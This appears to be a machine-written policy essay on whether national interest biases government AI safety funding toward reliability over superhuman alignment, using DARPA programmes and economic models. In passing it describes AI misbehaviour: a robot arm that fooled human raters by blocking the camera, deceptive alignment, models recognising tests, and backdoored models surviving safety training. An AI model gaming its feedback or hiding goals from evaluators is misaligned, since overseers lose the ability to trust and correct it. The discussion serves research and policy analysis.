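# Does national interest tilt government AI safety funding toward near-term reliability and away from superhuman alignment?

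## What is the claim, and how would a tilt show?

AI safety research is the study of how to stop artificial intelligence systems from causing unintended harm. Companies, charities and governments all pay for it. Governments do so partly because they want AI that their soldiers can trust and their industries can sell. The worry is that these motives shift public money towards making today's systems dependable, and away from the harder problem of making sure that systems more capable than people do what people want.

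Suppose a drone's classifier, a program that labels what its camera sees, mistakes a lorry for a tank in fog. Somebody will find out, because the lorry is there to look at afterwards. But if an AI research agent writes long mathematical proofs in areas where no mathematician can follow it, nobody may ever notice a hole in one of them. The organisers of the *AI for Science* workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, write that AI systems already produce scientific claims faster than scientists can verify them.

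The drone lacks robustness, the ability to perform as intended despite unusual inputs (here, fog) or deliberate attack. Its operator might also want explainability, which means the system gives its user reasons for its outputs. Research on both, along with certification and testing, counts as near-term reliability because its benefit comes from making current systems work as specified for their operators.

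The research agent instead needs scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people supervise systems on tasks too hard for people to check directly. People can fail to supervise systems even on surprisingly easy tasks. *Off Target* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes an experiment in which human feedback trained a robotic arm to grasp objects. The arm learned to put itself between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the people watching the video. The research agent would be deceptively aligned if it wrote sound proofs during testing because passing the tests served some different goal. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, makes such deception easier. CNAS reports that in some of Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be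 in a test, compared with less than 10 percent for the model before it.

Researchers can respond in a couple of ways without trusting the agent's word. Interpretability means working out how a model's internal computation produces its behaviour, which might reveal the other goal. AI control means limiting the harm a system can do even if its goals are not the intended ones, for instance by running the agent on a machine without internet access. Research on superhuman alignment goes further and tries to make systems pursue intended goals when people can no longer judge their work unaided.

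CNAS gives a good reason not to treat all of this as one reliability problem. A more capable version of a system does better if the only problem was a lack of capability, but if the system has learned the wrong objective, a more capable version may only be better at pursuing it.

### Three claims in one

The worry about government money combines three claims: states fund safety research for national advantage, that motive shapes which problems they fund, and the problems they leave out are underfunded even when everyone's spending is counted. Any one of these could be true without the others. A defence ministry might care only about winning wars and still conclude that it has to solve deceptive alignment to win them. Or it might ignore superhuman alignment while companies and charities fund plenty of work on it.

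No author seems to have argued for the whole chain. People argue for pieces of it, usually on the way to some other conclusion.

National advantage is the easiest part of the claim to support, because the funders state it in their documents. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, runs a university programme called AI Forge. Its partners are the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). DARPA's guide for applicants, *AI Forge* (2026), gives the aim as American "AI dominance" resting on systems as secure and reliable as they are capable. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly interprets a presidential order of June 2026 to mean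 that AI is both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

The wording of official documents is weak evidence of motive, though, because an official who cared about alignment for all humanity's sake, but needed the Pentagon's money, would write the same sentences. *Our priority research areas*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), is vaguer. It refers to "our collective security", which could mean Britain's or everybody's. National and global motives also needn't compete. Work on the drone in fog may be a joint product, meaning that it yields both a benefit the payer keeps (better drones) and a benefit everyone shares (a published method). An economic model of state funding can start from that idea.

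There is a decent case that the motive changes what governments buy. CNAS connects the military's attachment to testing with failures of the Patriot missile system. In 1991 a timing error in a Patriot battery let a Scud through, which killed 28 American soldiers, and in 2003 Patriots shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. Decades of spending on testing and verification followed. The Federation of American Scientists makes a similar argument in *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, where it reasons that the needs of the armed forces call for more benchmarking of AI models. When DARPA launched AI Forge, it named the qualities the drone's owner would ask for: reliability in high-stakes settings, understandability to operators and security in contested environments. In its AI strategy of January 2026, which CNAS quotes, the Defense Department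 accepts that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment".

Rosenblatt and Berg (2025) argue in *Can the U.S. Trust AI With National Security?* that American defence procurement treats alignment as an afterthought. They think this is because the Pentagon has misread the national interest, not because of the interest itself. Systems that operate on their own for long periods need stable objectives and shutdown procedures they can't get around, so in their view a state seeking its own advantage should pay for alignment. CNAS comes close to the same position. It argues that armed forces have so far held AI back because it wasn't capable enough, but that as this changes, trust in its goals may become the limit on what they can hand over to it. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, posted on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, welcomed the programme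 as a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military systems.

If they are right, any tilt comes from shortsightedness and might go away as generals learn more. Otherwise, it comes from national interest itself and will last.

 

There are reasons to discount the optimists a little. Rosenblatt runs AE Studio, which does alignment research, and Berg is a research director there, so they have a stake in the answer. The company's essay, *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, cites ten studies in which alignment techniques also improved performance. Most of those techniques improve answers that people can already check, such as solutions to maths problems. The studies are good evidence that reliability has benefits, but much weaker evidence that a state would gain from work on proofs that nobody can follow.

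CNAS argues that AI companies competing for market share find it hard to justify moving talent and computing power to future problems. Rosenblatt and Berg want government to pay for the same reason. But DARPA also calls its own list of challenges "underfunded and under-explored". That list is full of military reliability problems that companies skip because they bring no quick profit, so the kind of work a tilt would favor is also said to lack money. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, find that safety researchers and researchers on present-day harms such as bias both warn of underinvestment. They also describe a "distraction argument", which holds that work on existential risk already takes money and attention from people whom AI is harming now. Someone who accepts that argument could agree that governments tilt toward near-term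 work and approve of it.

### Sorting the research

Checking any of this against budgets requires sorting research into three classes. Class 1 is near-term reliability. Class 2 is shared work, which is useful for current systems and also addresses a failure expected to worsen with capability. Class 3 is superhuman alignment. To classify a project, it helps to ask what goes wrong without it and whether that failure gets worse as systems improve.

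Some cases are easy. AI Forge includes a challenge to build benchmarks for robustness that certification officials can rely on, and that is near-term reliability. Detecting hidden behaviour is shared work. Anthropic researchers, in a study that CNAS describes, trained models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared, and the models passed standard safety evaluations and kept the hidden behaviour through further safety training. An army would like to find such a trigger today, and the search matters more as models get better at concealment. For superhuman alignment, AISI's Alignment Project asks how to design systems that do not attempt dangerous actions in the first place. A grant under that heading to keep an agent honest in proofs too hard for people to check would be a clear case. (AISI also asks how to stop such actions even when a system attempts them, which is AI control.)

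Interpretability is hard to classify because it covers work in three categories. DARPA defines it as making the behaviour, decisions and impacts of AI understandable to humans, which is broad enough to include explainability. Under that heading in its guide, DARPA asks for automatic explanations suited to different users, which is near-term reliability, and for the internal mechanisms that cause a model's decisions, which is shared work. It also asks how to evaluate scientific results from systems that surpass human experts, and suggests scalable oversight as one method, which belongs with superhuman alignment. Each project therefore has to be classified by what it promises to deliver. A project that studies a model's internals counts as shared work by default. It counts as near-term reliability if it delivers only an explanation for an operator, and as superhuman alignment if its purpose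 is to supervise work that humans can't check.

Reasonable people will still disagree about how to classify particular grants, and their choices can greatly change the result. Suppose an agency spends $50 million on near-term reliability, $40 million on shared work and $10 million on superhuman alignment. The split is 90 to 10 if the shared work counts as reliability, but even if it counts as alignment. A finding of tilt that depends on this choice is weak, so shared work should be kept separate.

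Counting keywords won't show whether funding tilts toward near-term reliability and away from superhuman alignment. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 conference papers, filtered them with 216 keywords and a language model, and sorted the remaining 6,442 by their balance of safety and ethics words, labelling 9.5 percent mixed. That method works for their question, but their definition of safety research runs from robustness to existential risk, so it would count research on drones in fog together with research on unreadable proofs.

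### Misleading names

Programme titles can also mislead. DARPA uses "AI control" for techniques that make systems reliably carry out human intent, a much wider idea than limiting the harm from a system with the wrong goals. Under that title, its guide includes both keeping records of where software components came from and building sealed environments on the assumption that the agent inside may be untrustworthy. On the forum site that GovSignals hosts for AI Forge, the challenge of verifying science beyond human expertise has moved from "AI Interpretability" to "AI Assurance". Anyone counting titles would record a change of priorities, though the problem is much the same. Funding also gives people a reason to choose titles carefully. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* worried that companies would pass off capabilities work as safety work to collect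 subsidies.

The most confusing name is "Super Intelligence", which President Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September 2026 to write in place of "artificial intelligence". The order's text, printed by the Hindustan Times in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, applies the new term to whatever an existing statute already called artificial intelligence, which presumably includes spam filters. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) is the institute's general AI page under a new title. NSF's *Super Intelligence* page now dates the foundation's investments in super intelligence research to the early 1960s, and its link for finding grants in the field still runs a search for "artificial intelligence". The AI Forge forum site lists CAISI as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

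None of this means that Washington has started funding superhuman alignment. Agencies don't have to rename older grants and contracts, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, so a search of federal awards for the new phrase could show a jump from autumn 2026 that reflects only the change in wording. The phrase's meaning may change again, since the president's science adviser has 60 days to propose a legal definition. A House bill to ban "artificial superintelligence" uses that similar term quite differently, defining it as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

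### From announcements to a finding

A call for proposals shows only what an agency would like to buy. AI Forge's guide lists fifteen challenges, and DARPA expects to make several awards of $750,000 to $3 million or more, each for up to a year. If the winning teams all work on robustness, the programme will have funded near-term reliability, regardless of what else the guide lists. In August 2026 GovSignals' *About AI Forge* page listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects, so only the programme's intentions could be classified then.

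People outside government can't tell whether secret spending goes to near-term reliability or superhuman alignment. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, provides for classified benchmarking of AI models, according to *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, a machine-written summary in the AGORA database of AI policy that no editor had yet reviewed. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* also reported secret benchmarking. Secret work may include more than near-term testing, since intelligence agencies have obvious reasons to care about models that deceive. Public spending figures could therefore overstate or understate a tilt.

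A state can tilt towards reliability and still be one of the largest funders of superhuman alignment, because a small share of a large budget can be a large sum. If one country spends $1 billion on AI safety research and puts 5 percent of it into superhuman alignment, while another spends $40 million and puts in half, the first has a much more lopsided portfolio but gives superhuman alignment $50 million, against $20 million from the second. For scale, the NSF says it invests over $700 million a year in AI of every kind, and 1 percent of that would pay for nine of AI Forge's smallest projects.

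A government's AI safety funding is tilted if it gives a larger share to near-term reliability, and a smaller share to superhuman alignment, than a stated baseline would. The baseline might be another government's spending, the same agency's earlier grants, or the priorities that experts report in surveys. The same budget can be tilted relative to one of these but not another, so a claim of tilt isn't very informative without a baseline.

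Even a clear tilt would not show that national interest caused it. Most applicants may have proposed reliability research, which is easier to test and finish within a one-year grant. Comparing agencies within one country helps narrow down the cause. If a civilian science funder with no responsibility for weapons funds the same mix of research as the defence ministry, military need probably isn't the explanation, although economic advantage still could be.

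## Why might a state that counts only its own citizens pay for reliability first?

A government that cares only about its own citizens might still pay for alignment, because they would die in a catastrophe too. Whether it pays for reliability first depends on how much of the benefit from each kind of work reaches its citizens, and on whether someone else would fund that work anyway.

Cornes and Sandler (1984), in *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods*, modeled how much of a joint product a self-interested buyer will buy. Their buyer is a person, but they also apply the result to countries in a military alliance, so it carries over to states that fund research.

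The buyer divides a fixed income between ordinary goods and some activity that costs p per unit. Each unit of the activity produces β units of a private benefit, which only the buyer enjoys, and γ units of a public benefit, which adds to a total that everyone enjoys. The buyer takes other people's purchases as given and keeps buying until one more unit is worth exactly its price:

p = βv + γw

Here v is what the buyer would give for one more unit of the private benefit, and w is what the buyer would give for one more unit of the public benefit. The equation leaves out what everybody else would give. If W stands for that amount, the right quantity for the whole group satisfies a different equation:

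p = βv + γ(w + W)

Both v and w normally fall as the buyer gets more of each benefit. Without the γW term, the right-hand side drops to p sooner, so the buyer stops too early. This is why a self-interested state underfunds the public part. If the activity has no public benefit, γ is zero and leaving out the term makes no difference.

A research grant is usually a yes-or-no decision, so we can use a simpler model. Suppose a project costs k, brings the state a private benefit b, and brings the world a public benefit B, of which a share s goes to the state's own citizens. The state gains from paying if b + sB is more than k, while the world gains if b + B is more than k. When the cost lies between those two sums, a selfish state turns down a project even though the world would gain from it. But sB need not be small in this model.

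### Two projects for $100 million

The numbers in this example are invented. A country of 100 million people has $100 million to spend and must choose between two projects that each cost $100 million. The reliability project makes the army's drones and the country's factory robots fail less often, which is worth $300 million. The alignment project lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone in the country by one in a million, which saves 100 citizens on average. American agencies routinely value a life at $10 million or more when they set safety policy (Jones 2025, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*). At $10 million each, 100 lives are worth $1 billion.

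Suppose an alignment project reduces the risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people on Earth, and that this is worth $80 billion to the world. A country of 100 million people receives one eightieth of that benefit, or $1 billion. That is still much more than the modest benefit it would get from reliability work, so a government that counts only its own citizens would still favor alignment.

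If another country would achieve the same reduction anyway with 90 percent probability, the project makes a difference only one time in ten, and its value falls to $100 million, which just covers the cost. If only a fifth of that value comes within the period the budget office considers, the project is worth $20 million in that period, and reliability work is worth fifteen times as much.

The result depends heavily on the assumed one-in-a-million reduction, so the table repeats the calculation for reductions ten times smaller and ten times larger. The return from reliability is $300 million in every case.

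| Cut in the chance of catastrophe | Value of alignment to the country | If another country would do it with 90% probability | If, in addition, only a fifth counts in the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10 million | $100 million | $10 million | $2 million |
| One in a million | $1 billion | $100 million | $20 million |
| One in 100,000 | $10 billion | $1 billion | $200 million |

Alignment beats reliability in only three of the nine cases. In the bottom right-hand corner it returns twice its cost and still loses.

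Nobody knows what $100 million of alignment research would achieve, but the example isn't absurd. Shulman and Thornley estimate in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that spending $400 billion would lower the chance of a global catastrophe over ten years by at least 0.1 percentage points, and more plausibly by 0.5. If every dollar reduced the risk equally, $100 million would lower that chance by between one in 4 million and one in 800,000. This is only a rough guide, because their estimate covers nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI.

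So self-interest alone can make a country favour reliability more than a funder that counted everyone's lives would, but only if the reduction in risk from alignment is small enough. If the reduction is one in 10 million, alignment is worth $8 billion to the world but only $100 million to the country, so the country picks reliability even if it isn't free-riding or short-sighted. If the reduction is larger than about one in 3 million, the country's own interest favours alignment too, and a tilt towards reliability needs some other cause.

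The country's size matters too. A country of 5 million people would get $50 million in benefits from the original alignment project, half its cost. Small countries therefore have a reason to stay out even if they are sure nobody else will pay.

### What could reverse the ranking

Free-riding is the most obvious possible explanation. Cornes and Sandler prefer the term "easy riding", because most people who rely on others still contribute something, but less than they should. Their example is NATO, which relied on nuclear deterrence in the 1960s. Deterrence protects an ally whether or not it has paid, and protecting another ally doesn't reduce the protection for the rest. Conventional forces are different, because the same troops can't guard two borders at once and their government can withdraw them.

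Cornes and Sandler report that earlier predictions of free-riding fit the 1960s well. Then NATO adopted a doctrine of flexible response, which they date to 1973, and European allies had to prepare for a conventional war on their own soil. Murdoch and Sandler predicted that each ally would become less inclined to cut its spending when the others spent more, and their tests on nine allies strongly supported this.

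Published alignment research is more like NATO's nuclear deterrent, and reliability research is more like its members' troops. If France makes its own drones work in fog, Poland's drones don't improve much. The comparison is imperfect because other countries can use published robustness methods too. It also leaves out that NATO had a rich ally that was certain to pay for the deterrent.

Without an ally like that, each country may leave alignment to the others. Suppose two copies of the invented country must each choose one of the two projects without seeing the other's choice. Each should pick reliability if it thinks the other is more than 70 percent likely to pick alignment, because it then expects more than $700 million of the $1 billion benefit from alignment without paying for it, plus $300 million from reliability. If both pick alignment with exactly 70 percent probability, neither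 has a reason to change, and there is a 9 percent chance that nobody works on alignment. With ten such countries, each again with no reason to change, the chance is 26 percent. Neglect becomes more likely as the number of potential funders grows because each country has more others to rely on.

In other outcomes, one country pays and the rest free-ride. Cornes and Sandler show that this can happen even between identical buyers, because they started with different expectations of each other.

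A state may also spend more when others do, the opposite of free-riding, if the private and public benefits are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. Cornes and Sandler (1994), in *The Comparative Static Properties of the Impure Public Good Model*, found that this can happen even without any effect from changes in income. Alignment research could work this way. If researchers in Toronto publish a method for supervising very capable systems, owning such systems may become worthwhile for the US government, which then has a reason to pay for adapting the method to its own systems.

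Short horizons are another possible cause, although ordinary discounting has a smaller effect than one might expect. Shulman and Thornley report that the US office that reviews regulations tells agencies to discount future benefits at 3 and 7 percent a year. Even at 7 percent, a benefit loses four-fifths of its value only when it is about 24 years away. The last column of the table therefore holds only if the catastrophe is a generation away or officials ignore everything after the next few budgets.

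Some people think defence officials plan only for the near term. ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview with a former US Navy secretary, discusses why present bias and slow adaptation leave the national security establishment unprepared. But short-term thinking reduces alignment funding only if the danger is far away. Rosenblatt and Berg wrote in December 2025 that the heads of leading AI labs expected systems to match human experts in every cognitive domain within 12 to 18 months. A finance minister who believed that could fund alignment even while planning only for the near term.

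Doubt about the risk can have the same effect as a short horizon. An official may think the danger is imaginary, or that research won't reduce it. Such doubt should lower the value of the alignment project, but not to zero. If the project has a 10 percent chance of working as described and a 90 percent chance of doing nothing, it is worth $100 million instead of $1 billion. But an agency that wants proof before it pays will in practice value the project at zero, because nobody can point to a catastrophe that a grant prevented.

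A related question is who gets promoted. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) studied workers who divide their effort between several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. A bonus for a measurable task makes people work harder on it and, if that leaves less effort for the rest, neglect what the employer can't measure. Teachers paid more for higher test scores may stop teaching what the tests leave out. If the neglected task matters enough, the employer can do better with a flat salary than with a bonus.

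A programme manager at a research agency might have 100 hours a month to divide between robustness and alignment. Time spent on robustness raises a benchmark score that the manager's superiors can see, while time spent on alignment may or may not help with systems that don't exist yet. If the superiors reward the score, the manager will spend all 100 hours on robustness, even if they would have preferred 50 on each.

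If measurement tilts funding toward near-term reliability, national interest isn't really the cause. The tilt doesn't require anyone to put their nation first, be short-sighted or doubt the risk, and a charity that judged its staff by benchmark scores would have it too. A national mission can make it worse, though. For example, AI Forge's promise of secure and reliable systems is much easier to check in a drone than in a superhuman researcher.

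Holmström and Milgrom also suggest giving the hard-to-measure tasks to different people, whose pay doesn't depend on a score. That might help explain why Britain, which has a separate institute for AI security, looks like an exception.

Armed forces have an extra reason to favour work they can measure. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that defence systems must meet assurance frameworks that follow established risk thresholds, and that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, should get no exemption. A reliability grant can help a system meet a threshold, but there is no threshold for aligning a system that nobody has built. The paper also says that AI developers have replaced traditional safety methods with vaguer ones to speed up military adoption. If that's true, armed forces may not even be buying the reliability their own rules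 require, let alone alignment.

### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis would buy

Shulman and Thornley think a self-interested country should pay for a lot of this work. They use the same kind of cost-benefit analysis for global catastrophes that American agencies already use for things like road safety, and they deliberately leave out the value of future generations.

In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. With fewer than 9 billion people alive, each American would have at least a five in nine chance of dying in one. Lowering the chance of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would therefore save about 181,500 American lives on average. They value each life at $7 million, the lowest figure in the US Department of Transportation's range, and discount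 the total at 7 percent a year for ten years, which puts the value of the lives saved at $646 billion. They estimate that the measures that would reduce the risk by this much would cost less than $400 billion.

The benefit goes mostly to voters, since about 80 percent of the years of life saved would belong to Americans alive today. Those years alone are worth $517 billion. Assuming a 0.5 percentage point reduction in risk, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

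AI safety and governance account for up to $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs they list, and most of the rest would go to preventing pandemics. But the AI research they have in mind is mainly the kind that governments would neglect if they favored near-term reliability. They want governments to fund interpretability research and alignment research, which aims to ensure that even very powerful systems do what people intend.

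They don't estimate how much of the reduction in risk would come from the AI work. On their cautious figures, $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by about one in 65,000. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates they use, puts the existential risk from AI at 10 percent over a century. Spread evenly, that is about 1 percent per decade, so the money would have to remove about one seven-hundredth of the risk. If Ord's figure is ten times too high, the money would have to remove about a seventieth, which still doesn't sound impossible.

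Free-riding is a more serious problem for their argument. If there is a 90 percent chance that other countries would do the same work, the 0.1-point case fails, because $400 billion would then buy about $65 billion of benefits. In the most favourable case, the benefits would still be about twice the cost. Strictly speaking, their estimate should already exclude any catastrophe that other countries would have prevented, since they ask how often American spending would make the difference. They acknowledge that they lack the space to defend the estimate fully.

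A state may have no one to free-ride on, though. Shulman and Thornley put spending on catastrophic AI risk at less than $100 million a year, although that estimate dates from 2020. They also point out that countries can bargain. A measure that cost $1 trillion for the same 0.1-point reduction would be too expensive for the United States alone, but worthwhile for a group of countries that split the bill. In the model, the group has a larger s than any of its members.

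Shulman and Thornley don't expect governments to follow this advice unprompted. They write that many people would benefit from a safer world, but few have an interest in working for one, and politicians and regulators have little incentive to try. If they are right, a country that neglects alignment is failing to look after its own citizens, rather than looking after them at the world's expense.

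Jones asks what share of its income a society should spend to lower the existential risk from AI. His model has a single decision-maker who stands for everyone. Money spent on safety can't be spent on anything else, but it lowers the chance that everyone dies at the end of a period of about ten years. If m is the share of income that goes to safety, the best choice satisfies:

m / (1 − m) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

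Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1 percent, and Jones thinks a value of at least 0.01 is plausible. He assumes a 1 percent risk. An average American's remaining life is worth about 180 times a year's consumption. Multiplying these three numbers gives 1.8 percent, so the country should spend a little under 2 percent of its income on safety.

That is a rough estimate. When Jones solves the full model with his preferred numbers, the right amount to spend is 15.8 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) every year. Across his 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the average was 8.1 percent, but in 33.1 percent of runs the right amount was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that Jones would spend at least 1 percent of American GDP, or more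 than $310 billion a year. That is over 400 times what the NSF says it invests in AI of every kind.

The 15.8 percent figure seems inconsistent with Jones's assumptions. He assumes that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the risk that money can remove, and he calculates that removing all of that risk is worth 60 percent of a year's GDP. The country would therefore spend a year's GDP for a benefit worth only about 30 percent of that. Yet the optimal spending in his model is even higher, since 15.8 percent a year for ten years adds up to about 1.6 years of GDP. The calculation appears to compare the benefits of ten years' spending with the cost of one year's.

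A larger risk would justify the spending, and so would cheap ways to reduce it. Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the existential risk at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At 5 percent, spending a year's GDP would bring benefits worth a year and a half of GDP. In Jones's model, the first billion dollars achieve hardly more than the hundredth billion, whereas Shulman and Thornley expect the first money to do much more good than later money because the world has spent so little. For an agency with a few million dollars to give away, their assumption matters far more than the best share of GDP to spend.

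Jones's model has only one country, so its decision-maker can't wait for another country to pay. According to Gilson, though, Jones describes the race between AI labs as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab reasons that the others will carry on whatever it does. Governments can reason the same way about safety budgets. The model also doesn't separate alignment research from other ways to lower the risk, so it can't be used to decide whether reliability should come first.

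### Alignment as an advantage

Shulman and Thornley's argument rests on preventing catastrophe, a benefit that states share. Rosenblatt and Berg add a private benefit, arguing that whoever solves the technical problems of alignment "builds more capable systems and wins the race." In the simple model, this increases b for the alignment project, and a state keeps the private benefit even if others would have prevented the catastrophe.

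In the invented example, alignment was worth $20 million after both discounts, so b would have to be $280 million for alignment to match reliability. Suppose the country expects to own a superhuman system that would be worth $100 billion to it if the system followed instructions. The alignment project would then have to raise the chance that the system follows instructions by a little under 0.3 percentage points. That seems a small increase, provided that the government does expect to own such a system, and soon enough for the budget office to count it.

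Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the leader in superintelligence would have a decisive military advantage, with billions of automated scientists inventing new technologies day and night. The Center for AI Policy replied that his reasoning fails unless somebody solves the alignment problem. On this view, alignment and capability are complements, because a country gains little from automated scientists that work for someone else or for themselves.

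AE Studio uses history to support its argument. The designers of the F-16 fighter insisted on a light, agile aircraft when many military leaders wanted something heavier, and air forces around the world later bought it. The closest parallel the company offers in AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. AE Studio writes that researchers developed the method to make models less toxic and dangerous, and that leading labs adopted it mainly because it made the models much better at their tasks.

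That example shows that alignment research can have a private benefit, but it isn't a good example of national advantage. The major labs all use the technique, so it gives none of them a lead. They also had a commercial reason to pay for it themselves, which makes it an odd model for government funding.

Rosenblatt and Berg would reply that public money should go to the security problems that companies neglect, as it did with cryptography. They want new research programmes, computing power reserved for alignment in major Pentagon AI contracts, and special zones on federal land where AI developers would have to meet alignment requirements. Rosenblatt has also called for a "Manhattan Project" that would prioritise both capabilities and alignment.

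A state can't easily share a method for controlling superhuman systems and keep the advantage the method gives it. Publishing the method would let rivals use it too, and the state would lose its lead. But if the state keeps the method secret, its rivals may build systems that nobody controls, and its own citizens could die in the resulting catastrophe. A state that takes this risk seriously should therefore want its rivals to have the method. Because the national lead and the shared safety partly compete, an advocate who counts both in full overstates the total benefit.

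The advantage might also be very small. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that safety has so little effect on the race that it's unclear whether it helps or hurts. The post mainly answers people who fear that safety will slow America down, but its argument also applies to the hope that safety will help America win. If safety barely affects who wins, b is close to zero, and the case for paying has to rest on avoiding the catastrophe.

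Even if the advantage is real, it is a stronger reason to fund some kinds of alignment research than others. Rosenblatt and Berg mostly want the Pentagon's contracts to pay for shared work, such as interpretability and removing hidden behaviours that an enemy could trigger. A general could want all of it and still see no reason to pay for work on supervising an AI whose research no human can follow, unless he expected to command that AI.

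## What have American defence and intelligence agencies paid for?

In November 2024, officials from DARPA's Information Innovation Office told prospective contractors that they wanted trustworthy AI agents with superhuman competence at national security tasks. In their slides, *I2O Office Wide Proposers Day* (2024), they warned that agents will be able to deceive their users and may be able to tell when they are being tested. They called agents a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the thinking people can do, and cited the Anthropic study in which hidden behaviour survived safety training.

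The people who plan DARPA's AI research knew about the elements of deceptive alignment but have mostly funded other work. The way DARPA sets up a programme is a large part of the reason.

### How DARPA sets up a programme

DARPA hires outside organisations to do its research. A programme manager, who stays for three to five years, chooses a problem, divides it into projects and decides whom to fund. *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs* (Cheney and Van Atta, 2019) describes a typical case in which the manager combines a Defense Department need with researchers' idea of what is possible to create a programme with hard technical goals, a deadline and a budget. The manager then has to persuade the office director, and finally the director of DARPA, to approve it.

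The manager must be able to answer a list of questions written by George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977. Most are questions any funder would ask, such as what is new in the approach and how much it will cost. The two that are hard to answer for alignment research are "Who cares?" and the request for mid-term and final "exams" to check for success.

DARPA's SABER program (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) pays for a red team to attack military vehicles in the field and find their weaknesses. Armies already use drones and gun turrets that rely on AI, but nobody knows how easily an enemy could fool them. DARPA says researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks that fool AI in laboratories, where they control the data and can see the AI's inner workings.

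The exams come in two exercises of nine months each, the first against a self-driving ground vehicle and the second against a drone. Each exercise has four experiments. The first sets a baseline, and the later ones should beat it by 10, 20 and 40 percent. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, gives the score as:

R = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

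P is the share of normal performance that the vehicle keeps under attack. T and C are the time and money the attack took, scaled to a common range, and the three weights θ add up to one. A higher R means a more effective red team.

Suppose the weights are equal and the vehicle normally averages 20 km/h. If an attack slows it to 10 km/h, P is 0.5, and if T and C are also 0.5, R is 2. An attack that slows the vehicle to 5 km/h for the same time and money raises R to 2.4, a 20 percent improvement, which is enough to pass the third experiment. To pass the fourth, the team would have to slow the vehicle to about 1.4 km/h, or find a cheaper or faster attack.

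SABER also has a built-in user, a government team that uses the contractors' tools in the exercises. DARPA cares a great deal about handing tools to users, which it calls transition. It paid for a study, the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *Transitioning DARPA Technology* (2001), that lists and rates its past transitions.

A programme can stop for lack of a user even when the technology looks good. By the summer of 1975, two companies had credible designs for an aircraft that would be hard to detect by radar. Heilmeier would not continue without the Air Force's backing, and the Air Force saw little value in such a plane. According to Cheney and Van Atta, the Pentagon's research chief, Malcolm Currie, eventually made a deal with the Air Force's chief of staff. The Air Force would support the project as long as the money didn't come out of its existing programmes, especially the F-16.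 The resulting prototype led to the F-117A, the first of a new generation of aircraft.

A manager who proposed a programme on scalable oversight for the AI research agent whose proofs nobody can follow would find the final exam awkward to design, but not impossible. The manager could ask people without mathematical training to supervise proofs that experts can check, and measure how often they catch the mistakes. "Who cares?" would be harder to answer. No branch of the armed forces owns such an agent, so no general can promise to use the method, and the proposal would probably fail at this step, before anyone had judged the research.

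The stealth aircraft had no eager user either, so an alignment programme could survive without one if somebody as senior as Currie wanted it. But Currie was responding to Soviet air defences that already existed, whereas an official seeking money for scalable oversight would have to point to a failure that hasn't happened yet.

Cheney and Van Atta warn against generalising from their nine cases, which they chose partly because information was available. They found that atypical programmes are common. A DARPA director can recruit a manager to pursue a personal interest, and researchers sometimes supply the idea themselves. Managers also have a lot of freedom, as Joshua Elliott, a DARPA programme manager from 2017 to 2023, discusses in Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs*. One manager who cared about superhuman alignment might be enough to start a programme.

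### What the older programmes found

DARPA planned its Explainable AI programme (XAI) in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). The programme was meant to help users understand, trust and manage AI systems. Some teams built models whose structure people could follow, while others changed neural networks to produce explanations along with their answers. Others left the original model unchanged, experimented with it from outside and fitted a simpler model that behaved in roughly the same way.

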